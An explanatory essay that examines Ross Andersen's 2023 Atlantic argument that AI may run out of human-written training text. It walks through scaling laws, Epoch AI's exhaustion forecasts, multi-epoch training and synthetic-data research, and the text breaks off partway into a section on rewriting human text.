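# Ross Andersen's "What Happens When AI Has Read Everything?" and the limits of human-written training text

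## What did Andersen's essay argue?

The journalist Ross Andersen published the essay *What Happens When AI Has Read Everything?* in the American magazine The Atlantic on 18 January 2023. He argues that AI might stop improving because language models, the programs behind chatbots, learn from good human prose, and people have written a limited amount of it. OpenAI had released ChatGPT seven weeks before the essay appeared. According to the review article *Introduction to Large Language Models (LLMs) for dementia care and research*, the chatbot reached 100 million users in January, faster than any earlier consumer app.

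The essay's central date, 2027, comes from *Will we run out of data?* (2022), a forecast by Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI. MIT Technology Review had already covered the data shortage on 24 November 2022, before ChatGPT was released and before Andersen's essay appeared in January 2023. Andersen added an argument about what a shortage of text would mean for the whole project of building an artificial mind.

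### Why more text seemed necessary

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each equal to about 0.8 of an English word. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a model goes through a very large body of text and at each point assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training software then adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers inside it, often many billions) to give the token that actually came next a higher probability.

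Loss measures how well a model predicts the next token. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true next token, averaged over a lot of text that the model has not seen. If a model gives the true token a probability of one in four, its loss at that point is ln 4, or about 1.39. Models with lower loss predict text better, and they have generally turned out to be more capable at other things too.

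A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts loss from the size of the model, the amount of training data and the computing power. The one that matters most here dates from 2022, when Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models of different sizes for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They fitted this formula to the results:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

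N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 1.69 is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and infinite text, since nobody can predict the next word of a sentence perfectly. The other two terms are the loss added by having a finite model and finite text.

The cost of a training run is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, so a lab with a fixed budget has to choose between a bigger model and more text. Compute-optimal training is the split that gives the lowest loss for the budget, and Hoffmann and colleagues' main estimate was about 20 tokens per parameter. They tested this by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. With about the same amount of computing, it beat DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had four times as many parameters but trained on only 300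 billion tokens.

By that standard, the best-known models of the time were trained on far too little text. GPT-3, the 2020 OpenAI model that ChatGPT grew out of, has 175 billion parameters, so it would have needed 3.5 trillion tokens at 20 per parameter. ISAW's *Research Recap*, an attempt by New York University's Institute for the Study of the Ancient World to estimate how much Latin ChatGPT's training text contains, puts GPT-3's training data at 499 billion tokens, about a seventh of that amount. Under the 2022 estimate, a lab that multiplies its computing budget by ten should use about three times as many parameters and three times as much text. The result meant that labs could no longer treat progress as mostly a matter of buying more chips, because they also needed to find more text.

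### From the library to the end of the web

Andersen's first paragraph compares training an AI to locking a pupil in a library for months without sleep, with a decent fraction of all surviving human text on the syllabus. This was a generous description of the models of the day. GPT-3's 499 billion tokens are about 400 billion words, or 4% of the ten trillion words that Andersen later gives for all digitized books and papers and much of the blogosphere. The fraction for the model that ran ChatGPT at its launch is unknown because OpenAI has not published the size of its training set, but the idea of a model trained on nearly all available text fits the near future better than it fits January 2023.

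Andersen also argues that the quality of training text matters. Models trained on books write much better than models trained on huge batches of social media posts, and good prose is very hard to produce. He then cites the forecast that programs like ChatGPT will run out of high-quality reading material by 2027, and concludes that AI's "hot streak could come to a premature end".

Andersen put the supply of good text at ten trillion words, or about 12.5 trillion tokens. He wrote that processing that much was "well within" the technical reach of GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. The estimate looks plausible, though perhaps high for books and papers alone. Library Genesis, one of the largest pirate libraries, holds more than 7.5 million books and 81 million research papers. At an assumed length of roughly 80,000 words a book and 5,000 words a paper, they total about one trillion words.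 The big scanning projects have digitized several times as many books.

The Christian Science Monitor's *AI needs more data. Will library stacks be their next frontier?* reported in 2025 that Harvard's collection of digitized library books for AI training contains an estimated 242 billion tokens, so one of the world's great libraries has so far supplied the equivalent of about 2% of Andersen's total. The same article reported that Meta trained its latest model on more than 30 trillion tokens, over twice that total, though Meta's count includes images and videos as well as text. Andersen was right that ten trillion words would be within technical reach, and they were by 2025.

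Books and papers are a small part of what people write. Billions of people add sentences to the internet every year, and many of those sentences sit in databases that social media companies own. Andersen thinks most random web text, Wikipedia excepted, makes poor training data, but concedes that future algorithms might "wring sense" from tweets, Instagram captions and Facebook statuses. Even this would only delay running out of text, because Andersen, citing Villalobos, expects AIs within a few decades to be able to take in hundreds of trillions of words, including everything people have so far put on the web.

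There are really two shortages in the essay, then, and they are decades apart. The 2027 date applies only to high-quality text. Running out of everything, tweets included, comes much later in Andersen's telling. A reader who remembers only that AI was due to run out of text in 2027 has merged the two. (Villalobos and colleagues later changed the picture: the abstract of their revised forecast, which The Living Library's *Will we run out of data?* reproduces, has training sets matching the whole stock of public human text between 2026 and 2032.)

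### Four premises

To get from a finite library to a halt in AI, the argument needs four things to be true:

- AI progress needs more text.
- Only good text counts.
- People produce good text slowly.
- Nothing can replace new human writing.

Andersen asserts the claims about quality and slow production more or less outright. He assumes the need for more text at the start and questions it near the end. His conclusion depends completely on the claim about replacement, but his wording is conditional: the streak "could" end, and, in the subtitle, the artificial mind "may never" become a reality "if" good prose runs out.

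The need for more text was close to common sense in the field at the time. *Ten years after ImageNet*, a March 2023 survey of AI research, presents it as a consequence of learning from data: "if data are not available, no progress can be made". But its examples are racial abuse, gender violence and pornography addiction, subjects on which organizations may not want to share the data they hold. Having no data at all on a question is a different problem from having ten trillion words and wanting twenty. In the second case, the DeepMind formula suggests that if D stops growing, the text penalty stays the same while a bigger model still shrinks the other penalty. Loss keeps falling, but more slowly, and each gain takes more compute. Going by the formula, even someone who accepts the rest of Andersen's argument should probably expect progress to slow rather than stop.

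The people who buy and collect training data seem to have agreed with Andersen about quality. Court filings made public in 2025 show a senior manager on Meta's Llama team telling colleagues that books mattered more than web data and that the company needed them quickly. This is evidence that a leading lab valued books highly, but not that ordinary web text is worthless, and the 499 billion tokens behind GPT-3 came mostly from the web. "Only good text counts" is too strong if taken literally. It is easier to believe that a word of good prose is worth several words of average prose, but this weaker claim makes the date when text runs out much less definite, because enough mediocre text can then make up for some missing good text.

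Andersen illustrates how slowly people produce new text by imagining that future AIs might absorb the entire written record in their first few months, then take a two-hour "reading vacation" each January to catch up on the previous year's books and papers. If reading the whole record took three months, two hours would cover about a thousandth of it. The true share of new text must be a good deal higher, since the scientific literature alone grows by several percent a year. His argument still holds, because a supply that grows by a few percent a year can't keep up for long with training sets that double every year or two.

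*Caveat Lector* (2024), a paper on language models in legal practice, argues that being able to train on more data does not guarantee that the data will stay available. It predicts that private individuals and professional content creators will increasingly object to the use of their work, gradually shrinking the amount available for training. On this view, the usable supply could fall even in a year when people write more than ever. Andersen touches on ownership in his remark about social media companies, but he is mainly concerned with a scarcity of talent, since good sentences are hard to write.

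The disagreement was sharpest over replacement. By September 2023, the British magazine Prospect was treating the shortage as settled. The subtitle of its article *What happens when AI trains itself?* (2023) states that AI will soon run out of human sentences and asks what options remain. In *no model collapse*, the essayist Gwern rejects the premise of a shortage. Gwern concedes that the Chinchilla result may mean models need more data, and that getting enough may take real engineering work or money, but denies that any hard limit exists ("it's there if you want it enough") and gives film and television as one example of material that labs had hardly touched.

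Andersen and Gwern disagree partly about what it means to run out of data. Andersen treats text as a finite supply that can be used up, while Gwern thinks data is more like an ore, where poorer deposits become worth digging once the price rises. If Gwern is right, Andersen's other premises could all be true, and training would become more expensive without ending the hot streak. Villalobos and colleagues themselves list possible ways around the limit in their revised abstract: model-generated text, learning from fields where data is plentiful, and methods that get more out of each word.

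### The thirteen-year-old

Late in the essay, Andersen questions the whole approach, suggesting that big data may eventually have diminishing returns. He writes that his 13-year-old son has taken in "orders of magnitude fewer words than ChatGPT" yet understands written text with far more subtlety, in a passage the blogger Ann Althouse quoted the day after publication. Andersen concludes that if the boy's mind runs on algorithms, they are better than AI's.

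The 2022 formula already included diminishing returns from more training text. The loss it attributes to limited text is about 0.18 with one trillion training tokens, 0.09 with ten trillion, and 0.05 with a hundred trillion. Each tenfold increase removes a little under half of what remains, so going from ten to a hundred trillion tokens, which would mean expanding from high-quality text to most of the web, reduces loss by about half as much as going from one to ten trillion. This assumes that the extra ninety trillion tokens are as good as the first ten trillion, which Andersen denies. The formula also doesn't measure how much such a reduction in loss would improve what a model can do.

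Published estimates support the claim about the son. In their call for papers for the BabyLM Challenge, a 2023 competition to train models on child-sized amounts of language, Alex Warstadt and colleagues put a child's exposure at 2 to 7 million words a year, or 26 to 91 million over 13 years. GPT-3's training set, at about 400 billion words, is between 4,000 and 15,000 times as large. (OpenAI used only about 300 billion of the set's 499 billion tokens in the training run, which lowers the ratio by two fifths.) Those estimates mostly concern speech, and a bookish teenager will also have read a lot. But even a child who heard or read 150 words a minute, 14 hours a day, every day from birth, would reach only about 600 million words by age 13, and GPT-3's training set would still be more than 600 times as large.

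What does this do to the argument? Quite a lot of damage, I would have thought Andersen's subtitle needed to take account of it.

 

If a human brain can reach a subtle understanding of text from fewer than a hundred million words, then ten trillion words are more than enough in principle, and the shortage comes from how labs trained models in 2022. Building an artificial mind would then require a better method of learning, and more text would be only one way to make up for not having one.

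Comparing word counts oversimplifies, however, because a child doesn't learn from words alone. Althouse objected that the boy has preferences, a place in the world, and a nervous system that feels fear and desire, and that an AI can only copy such things. Even a reader who doubts that last claim can accept that sight, touch and other people's replies carry a great deal of information that a word count leaves out. Evolution has also shaped the brain that does the learning. Some of GPT-3's training text, meanwhile, went toward learning facts about law, chemistry and medieval history that no 13-year-old knows. Andersen's judgment that the boy understands text better is also a parent's impression, not a test result.

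Althouse also had a more practical doubt about why adding more and more text should be the key to improvement. As a reader, Althouse gets more from returning to the very best things and from stopping to think and write about them. Though only a blogger's aside, this identifies a real weakness in the premise that progress needs more text. How much someone learns from text is different from how much text there is, and only the amount of text has an obvious limit.

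### "They are of us"

The essay ends by imagining that the shortage doesn't stop AI. If these systems someday surpass human cognition, Andersen writes, people will have to console themselves with the thought that AIs are made in their image. He says that AIs aren't aliens ("They are of us, and they are from here") and that they know humanity's oldest stories and use its names for the stars.

Andersen here treats AI's dependence on human writing, which the essay has so far presented as a weakness, as a kind of family tie. The thought is offered only as a consolation and doesn't support the case that text will run out. Some of it is poetic. Andersen has AIs watching the sun set over the oceans billions of times, but a model trained only on text has processed other people's descriptions of sunsets. A language model's habits of expression do come from human authors, but it doesn't follow that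 the model will share those authors' interests or wish them well. Althouse thought that a machine's knowledge of human stories ought to make people wary instead.

A model's kinship with human writers is closest when it learns from their books, letters and blog posts. If labs get around the shortage of human-written text by training models on text that other models wrote, the kinship remains but is less direct.

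## Where did the exhaustion date come from, and why did it move?

The forecast behind Andersen's 2027 date grew out of a blog post, *chinchilla's wild implications* (2022). In it, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist estimated how much high-quality text existed and used DeepMind's scaling law to work out how large a model it could support. According to *Will we run out of data?*, nostalgebraist concluded that there was too little such text to train a compute-optimal model more than 1.6 times the size of Chinchilla. A model at that limit would have about 112 billion parameters and need about 2.2 trillion tokens. GPT-3 is larger than that, so on this estimate there was too little high-quality text to train even a model of its size compute-optimally.

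Epoch AI's *Chinchilla scaling*, an attempt to reproduce DeepMind's results, reports that the formula's published constants fit the data poorly, and it lists nostalgebraist's post among the works that relied on them. But the shortage follows mostly from the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, which DeepMind had also reached by other methods.

### The first forecast

nostalgebraist had compared a model with a fixed pile of text. Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of ML data?*, put dates on the comparison by asking when fast-growing training sets would catch up with a slow-growing supply.

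There were two projections of how much text AI labs would need. One started from the largest training set in October 2022, which held about two trillion words, and assumed that training sets would keep doubling roughly every 16 months. The other estimated how much computing power labs could afford each year, then calculated how much text would produce the best model with that computing power.

Supply was harder to estimate, because nobody had a good way to measure the quality of text. Villalobos and colleagues relied on practitioners' judgment and looked at what labs had put into three well-known training sets. About half was scraped web pages and online conversations, and the rest was mainly books, scientific papers, news and code. They then counted what they could, which came to 0.6 to 1.8 trillion words of digitized books, 0.6 to 1 trillion words of papers, and the equivalent of 0.3 to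 4.2 trillion words of public code. Assuming that these would make up 30% to 50% of a good training set, they scaled up to a total of nine trillion words, with a range of 4.6 to 17 trillion. Andersen's ten trillion words is presumably this figure rounded up, in which case a fair part of what his essay treats as good prose is code.

Comparing supply with demand gave these median dates, with 90% ranges in brackets:

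| Stock | If past growth continues | If data follows computing power |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High-quality text | 2024.5 (2023.5–2025.7) | 2024.1 (2023.2–2025.3) |
| Low-quality text | 2032.4 (2028.4–2039.2) | 2040.5 (2034.6–2048.9) |

Villalobos and colleagues projected that high-quality text would run out before 2026, low-quality text between 2030 and 2050, and images between 2030 and 2060. The dates for low-quality text are very uncertain because estimates of the stock range from about 70 trillion to 70 quadrillion words. Reaching the top of that range would require recording things like phone calls and video meetings worldwide.

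Andersen's "by 2027" is a fair reading of the forecast. The full paper gives "before 2026" in its abstract, but its discussion has high-quality text likely to run out by 2027. Still, 2027 was the cautious outer edge. The best guess was 2024, only a year or so after the essay appeared, which makes Andersen's date milder than the forecast's own. (The 2024 medians look early even on the paper's central inputs. Two trillion words, doubling every 15.8 months, reach nine trillion in about August 2025.)

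The essay was much gloomier than its source about what the shortage would do to AI. Villalobos and colleagues put the chance that a lack of data would significantly slow the growth of training compute by 2040 at about 20%. They thought high-quality text would almost surely run out within a few years, but that the shortage probably wouldn't matter much before 2040.

These two beliefs are compatible. The exhaustion date is the point where two trend lines cross, and Villalobos and colleagues called the assumptions behind the lines "unrealistic" because they allow for no major innovations in data efficiency. Unlabeled text had never been scarce before, so nobody had tried very hard to use less of it, and the forecasters expected there to be plenty of easy ways to do so. A 20% chance does support Andersen's "could", but a reader of his essay would hardly guess that the forecasters put the chance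 of even a marked slowdown that low.

The 20% figure deserves limited weight. Villalobos and colleagues got it by polling some members of Epoch AI's team and taking the geometric mean, which pulls the result toward the lower answers. If one person says 5% and another says 80%, the geometric mean is 20%, while the ordinary average is 42.5%. They also asked about growth in computing, and a lab could keep buying chips while getting less and less improvement from them.

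### Rebuilding the 2024 version: supply

In June 2024, Villalobos and colleagues published a new version of *Will we run out of data?* that replaced the separate stocks of high-quality and low-quality text with a single effective stock. To calculate it, they took the amount of public human text, subtracted the part too poor to use, and multiplied the rest by a factor that reflects the benefit of training on the same text more than once.

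They began by estimating how many web pages Google indexes. They looked up how often 100 words, some common and some rare, appear in RefinedWeb, a large cleaned sample of the web, and how many results Google reports for each. If a word appears on one page in a thousand and Google reports 250 million results, the index holds about 250 billion pages. Estimates from single words are noisy, so they took the median of all 100, which was also 250 billion, with a 95% range of 100 billion to 1.2 trillion.

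At about 7,000 bytes of text a page and four bytes a token, the raw stock is:

250 billion × 7,000 ÷ 4 ≈ 440 trillion tokens

The published figure, a median of 510 trillion tokens, is a little higher because it comes from a simulation that draws the inputs from ranges. The simulation's results range from 130 to 2,100 trillion.

Most of this is spam, duplicates, menus and other junk. Villalobos and colleagues assumed that 10% to 40% would survive filtering, which leaves roughly 50 to 200 trillion tokens. A month earlier, Educating Silicon's *How much LLM training data is there in the limit* (2024) independently estimated 60 to 160 trillion tokens of high-quality web text. The agreement is encouraging, although the earlier figure is tentative.

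Models also benefit from training on the same text more than once, and Villalobos and colleagues allowed for this to multiply the effective amount of text by up to five. With middling values, such as keeping 20% of the text and a threefold gain from repetition, 510 trillion raw tokens become 306 trillion effective tokens. Their published estimate is 300 trillion, with a 90% range of 100 to 1,000 trillion.

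### Demand

The historical trend in the 2024 version has training sets growing 2.4 times a year. The projection from computing power needs two formulas. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so the total computing C for a model with N parameters and D tokens is:

C = 6ND

At 20 tokens per parameter, D = 20N, or N = D/20. Substituting this for N gives C = 6D²/20, and solving for D gives:

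D = √(20C/6)

For Chinchilla, which took about 5.9 × 10²³ operations to train, the formula gives 1.4 trillion tokens, the same number DeepMind used. The amount of text needed grows with the square root of the amount of computing, so it grows much more slowly than computing does.

The date itself takes only repeated multiplication. Large training sets in 2024 held roughly 10 to 15 trillion tokens. Growing 2.4 times a year, they would reach these sizes, in trillions of tokens:

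| Year | Starting from 10 | Starting from 15 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | 10 | 15 |
| 2025 | 24 | 36 |
| 2026 | 58 | 86 |
| 2027 | 138 | 207 |
| 2028 | 332 | 498 |

Both projections pass 300 trillion tokens in 2027 or 2028. Villalobos and colleagues combined them to get a median exhaustion date of 2028, with an 80% chance that the date falls between 2026 and 2032. They expected the largest training runs to use about 5 × 10²⁸ operations by then. For a run of that size, the square-root formula gives roughly 400 trillion tokens, so the forecast is self-consistent to within rounding.

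All of this assumes compute-optimal training, but labs often overtrain, which means training a smaller model on more text, because a smaller model is cheaper to run. Meta's Llama 3-70B, released in April 2024, used about ten times the compute-optimal number of tokens per parameter. Multiplying that ratio by k with the same training compute multiplies the text needed by √k, so fivefold overtraining takes 2.2 times as much text and hundredfold overtraining takes ten times as much. With demand for text growing 2.4 times a year, these bring the exhaustion date forward by about one year and about two and a half years, respectively. Villalobos and colleagues got similar results, with dates of 2027 for fivefold overtraining and 2025 for hundredfold. They thought that hundredfold overtraining could make commercial sense, depending on how much more customers would use a better model.

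A lab that has used all the text can also keep enlarging the model on the same data. By their estimate, this could deliver gains equivalent to up to another hundredfold increase in computing before progress levels off. But the estimate relies on DeepMind's 2022 formula, so the doubts about the formula's constants apply here too.

Fortune (2024) reported the forecast as tech companies exhausting their supply of training text, and quoted co-author Tamay Besiroglu comparing the process to a "literal gold rush". In the paper's calmer conclusion, Villalobos and colleagues expected the reliance on public human text to become unsustainable within a decade, but thought the field would likely get past the bottleneck with other data and better methods. The 2022 forecast also combined a fairly confident date with a much more relaxed view of what would happen afterwards.

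### Why the date moved from 2024 to 2028

Two findings from 2023 raised the estimate of usable text. In the first forecast, Villalobos and colleagues had identified good text largely by whether its source had passed some filter for usefulness, such as peer review, Wikipedia's editors or Reddit upvotes. They modeled the stock as a roughly even mix of scraped web text and curated material like books and papers. The RefinedWeb team then showed that models trained only on carefully filtered web text can match or beat those trained on curated collections. Because the web is so much larger than those collections, this raised the estimate about fivefold. Experiments by Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues on training with the same text more than once raised it by a further factor of two to five.

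Multiplying about ten trillion tokens by these factors gives 100 to 250 trillion, a little short of the new forecast's 300 trillion but well inside its range. The estimated supply had become about 30 times as large. Demand that grows 2.4-fold each year takes 3.9 years to grow 30-fold, which is almost exactly the gap between 2024 and 2028.

The close match is partly luck, because the estimate of demand had also changed. In 2022, Villalobos and colleagues estimated that training sets were growing by a factor of about 1.7 a year. At that rate, a stock 30 times larger would have delayed exhaustion by more than six years. The revised estimate had training sets growing faster, which shortened that delay by over two years.

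The date moved because researchers learned that ordinary web pages were better training material than they had thought, and that models could usefully be trained on them more than once. Neither the first forecast nor the revision depended on how fast people write. The finding about web pages bears directly on Andersen's premise that only good text counts. By the summer of 2023, fairly mundane filtering methods had already done much of what Andersen left to future algorithms.

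### How much do the weak points matter?

Even a large error in the supply estimate moves the date relatively little. If the stock is f times as large as estimated, the date moves by ln(f)/ln(2.4) years, so doubling the stock moves the date back about nine and a half months. Villalobos told Nature in December 2024 that even a "ten times increase" would add only around three years of scaling.

The largest doubt on the supply side is about quality. Researchers still have no agreed measure of it, and the share of web text worth keeping could be 10% or 40%, a difference that moves the exhaustion date by 1.6 years. A deeper problem is that the calculation treats every token that survives filtering as equally useful, so a paragraph from a textbook counts the same as one from a passable product review. Judging by how urgently the senior manager at Meta wanted books, the labs considered some kinds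 of text more useful than others.

Nobody knows how fast the web is growing. Google's index has fluctuated over the past decade without clearly growing, even though the number of internet users grows by 1.8% a year and Wikipedia by 2.6%. Villalobos and colleagues suggest that old pages may be vanishing about as fast as new ones appear, since between 2% and 16% of links stop working each year. They also suggest that Google may be holding its index at a fixed size, or that the methods may miss growth outside the West. The growth rate has little effect on the exhaustion date. A web that grew 10% a year for four years would be about 50% larger than one that didn't grow, but this would delay exhaustion by only five months.

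Publishers can also shrink the usable stock by refusing access, as *Caveat Lector* predicted they would. Shayne Longpre, who leads a volunteer group that audits AI training data, and colleagues studied three widely used collections of cleaned web text. According to Nature, they found that crawler restrictions covered less than 3% of the tokens in the best and most-used sources in 2023 and between 20% and 33% a year later. If the whole web lost the same share, the exhaustion date would arrive three to six months sooner.

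That may understate the damage, since the restrictions fall most heavily on the text that labs most want. But blocking crawlers doesn't delete the copies labs already have, and a publisher that blocks them may still sell a license. The New York Times and eight newspapers owned by Alden Global Capital have sued over the use of their articles. If the courts decide that publishers are owed payment, large companies can probably afford it. Longpre expects academic researchers to suffer most. For the biggest labs, the restrictions seem to make text more expensive rather than unavailable, which is closer to Gwern's picture than to Andersen's.

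The growth of demand is a bigger source of uncertainty than any of these. A separate Epoch AI page on trends in training data has language datasets growing 3.7 times a year, much faster than the 2.4 in the forecast. At that rate, the 10 to 15 trillion tokens of 2024 reach 300 trillion during 2026. But the page's list of models goes back to 2010, and recent growth between leading open models looks slower. It gives 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3 in April 2024 and 36 trillion for Qwen3, from the Chinese company Alibaba, a year later, which is an increase of exactly 2.4 times. (It also lists 150 trillion for gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released in August 2025, but only 23 trillion for the smaller model released the same day, so that entry is hard to interpret.)

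Demand could also grow more slowly. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights* for October 2026, the computing power of newly sold AI chips has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If the computing power used in the largest training runs grew only that fast, compute-optimal training sets would grow about 1.6 times a year under the square-root formula and wouldn't reach 300 trillion tokens until around 2031. At the original growth rate, even a stock of 1,000 trillion tokens would last only until about 2029, so the late end of the 2026–2032 range makes sense only if demand grows more slowly.

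### Later updates

Epoch AI's *What will AI look like in 2030?*, from September 2025, says that there is enough public human text for scaling to continue until at least 2027. It also says that the case for synthetic data has become stronger since the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. It does not give a new count of the text, and none of the group's data insights from mid-September to early December 2026 revises the earlier count.

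The full report, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, projects that the largest models of 2030 will use a thousand times as much computing as the largest of 2025, but says that finding data for them "may be challenging". Under the square-root formula, a thousand times the computing calls for about 32 times the text, and 32 times Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens is more than 1,100 trillion. That's nearly four times the effective stock and slightly above the top of its range. Epoch AI expects synthetic data, along with images, video and other kinds of data, to make up the difference.

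## What can replace new human writing?

The simplest remedy for a shortage of text would be to pay people to write more. According to *Will we run out of data?*, ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year, for hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. That's about 88 trillion tokens, less than a third of the effective stock. Private messages and closed social networks hold more, but Villalobos and colleagues estimate that training on them would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half, and call it a grave violation of users' privacy. Most research has gone into cheaper substitutes, beginning with text labs already have.

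### Training on the same text again

The 2024 forecast's allowance for repeated text is based on experiments by Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models, the largest with 8.7 billion parameters. In one comparison, a model of that size made four passes over 44 billion tokens, while another made a single pass over 178 billion. The model trained on repeated text used a quarter as much distinct text, and its final loss was only 0.5% higher.

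They fitted a formula in which each repeat is worth a little less than the one before. If U is the number of different tokens and R is the number of passes after the first, the training is worth a single pass over this many fresh tokens:

U × [1 + 15 × (1 − e^(−R/15))]

Four passes are worth 3.7 times the original text and sixteen passes 10.5 times, and no number of passes gets beyond 16 times. (The fivefold maximum in the 2024 forecast corresponds to fewer than six passes.)

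In the formula, loss never rises with repetition, but real models do get worse if the repetition goes on long enough. In *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026) trained small models on 10 to 100 million tokens. The loss on unseen text reached its lowest point after roughly 9 to 14 passes and then rose, while the loss on the training text kept falling, a pattern called overfitting.

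Suppose the training text includes a plumber's web page. Some of its content, such as the grammar and the way small businesses describe themselves, helps the model predict other pages. The phone number doesn't. The model can't predict the number on the first pass, but by the tenth it may have memorized it, which lowers the training loss but wastes parameters. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) analyzed a simplified version of this process and proved that a model can minimize its training loss by relying almost entirely on such page-specific details.

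Bigger models have more room for memorizing, so they overfit sooner. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, add a penalty for overfitting to DeepMind's 2022 formula. In its simplest version, the penalty is proportional to R × N / U, where R is the amount of repetition, N is the number of parameters and U is the amount of unique text. Doubling the parameters or halving the text therefore doubles the penalty. They tested a fuller version with 500 million tokens of text and a fixed computing budget. The 2022 formula, which treats repeated text as fresh, gave 700 million parameters and ten passes as the best choice. The new formula gave 2.2 billion parameters and three passes, and the resulting model had a loss of 2.88 instead of 3.02.

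The standard defense against overfitting is weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step. Patterns that recur throughout the text keep restoring the parameters that encode them, while a phone number that appears once per pass tends to fade. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked how much weight decay could achieve with unlimited computing power. They trained models of 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters on only 200 million tokens of web text and found that the largest models needed about 30 times the usual weight decay. They also trained several models on the same text from different random starting points and averaged their predictions.

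| Method, with 200 million tokens | Lowest loss |
| --- | --- |
| Usual weight decay, best model size and number of passes | 3.75 |
| Strong weight decay, one model | 3.43 (extrapolated) |
| Strong weight decay, many models averaged | 3.17 (extrapolated) |

The extrapolated figures are for infinitely large models, and in the last row for infinitely many of them, so no one can train them in practice. But the best group the researchers did train, five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, did as well as the usual method would with an estimated 3.75 times as much text.

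Averaging works because part of each model's error comes from chance, such as its random starting values, and models with different starting values make different chance errors. In the theory of Yang and colleagues, the loss of a group of E models is:

shared error + (one model's error − shared error) / E

With four models, only a quarter of the chance error remains. Adding more models doesn't reduce the shared error, because it includes whatever none of them could learn from the text. Running many models for every user would be expensive, so Kim and colleagues had a group of eight models generate text, then trained one small model on that text plus the original. This kept 83% of the improvement.

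Later work adds smaller gains. Xu and colleagues estimate that hiding random words of the input during training helps about as much as having 1.3 times as much text. In *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026) found that an earlier method reached its best loss, 3.35, with a modest computing budget and got worse with more computing. They reduced the loss to below 3.20 on the same 100 million tokens by adjusting the weight decay and learning rate to each model's size and averaging several models.

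A more radical proposal is to use a different kind of model. Diffusion language models learn to fill in randomly hidden words anywhere in a passage, and the hidden words change with each pass over the text. Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models*, estimate that one with 10 billion parameters could make about 1,100 passes over a trillion tokens before getting worse. They calculated that number from a fitted formula and did not do such a run. Much of the advantage may also come from comparing diffusion models with badly tuned ordinary models. In a test by Xu and colleagues, a diffusion model had a lower loss than an ordinary one with the usual weight decay (3.60 against 3.88). With strong weight decay, the losses were 3.48 and 3.42, which they call comparable.

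Nearly all of these experiments are tiny. Kim and colleagues used up to 1.6 billion tokens and Lovelace and colleagues up to 6 billion, while Qwen3's training set is 6,000 times larger than Lovelace's. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026), which used up to 3 billion tokens, warns that its conclusions may well change for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters on each token. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) reports that such models overfit more to repeated data.

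The amount of computing required may matter even more than scale. Muennighoff and colleagues found that getting the lowest loss out of 100 million tokens took around 7,000 times as much computing as one compute-optimal pass. Any lab can do that with 100 million tokens, but one that is already training on most of the usable web can't increase its computing that much. Even if the measured 3.75-fold gain carried over in full, it would delay exhaustion by only about a year and a half, with demand growing 2.4 times a year.

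### Text written by models

Synthetic text is plentiful. OpenAI's models were reportedly generating 100 billion words a day by early 2024, or 36.5 trillion a year. The fear is that training on this text makes models worse, a process called model collapse that Ilia Shumailov and colleagues described in 2023. A model trained on human text produces new text, the next model trains on that, and the cycle repeats. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that rare events and unusual turns of phrase appear less often with each generation, until the models' output becomes repetitive and predictable.

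Chance alone can make a rare expression disappear. Suppose an expression appears in one document in a million, and a model that has learned this frequency perfectly writes a million new documents. There's a 37% chance that none of them contains the expression. If none does, a model trained only on those documents can't learn it, and neither can later models trained only on that model's output.

Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in 2024 that this depends on discarding the human text. According to the summary of their result in *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026), the error stays bounded if each generation's output is added to the human text instead of replacing it. In the simple case of a model that fits a line to noisy data, replacing the data adds the same amount of error every generation, so ten generations produce ten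 times the error of one. If the data accumulates instead, the second generation's noise affects only half the data and adds a quarter as much squared error, the third adds a ninth, and so on. The total, 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, times the first generation's error.

This is a good answer to the fear of a downward spiral, since labs have no reason to delete their human text. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) also treats collapse as inevitable only when models train entirely on synthetic data. But Gerstgrasser's result doesn't show that synthetic text helps. Kim and colleagues object that Gerstgrasser's comparisons didn't hold the amount of data or computing constant. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a theoretical result in which as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving. That result and Gerstgrasser's can both be true,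 because an error can stay bounded without falling.

There is some direct evidence that model-generated text can help. Kim and colleagues had a model with 300 million parameters generate text, mixed that text with the original 200 million tokens, and trained a new model of the same size on the mixture. The new model's loss was about 3.43, compared with 3.57 for the best single model of that size trained on the human text alone. The generated text contained no outside information. The most likely explanation is that the new model in effect averages its own chance errors with those of the old one, so the method is closer to learning more from the same corpus than to adding to it.

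### Rewriting what people wrote

Rewriting keeps synthetic text tied to a human document. For example, a sentence saying that the Delphi method began in the American military in the 1950s might become a question about where the method came from, followed by the answer. The fact is the same, but a model that has memorized the original wording can't predict the new text from that alone.

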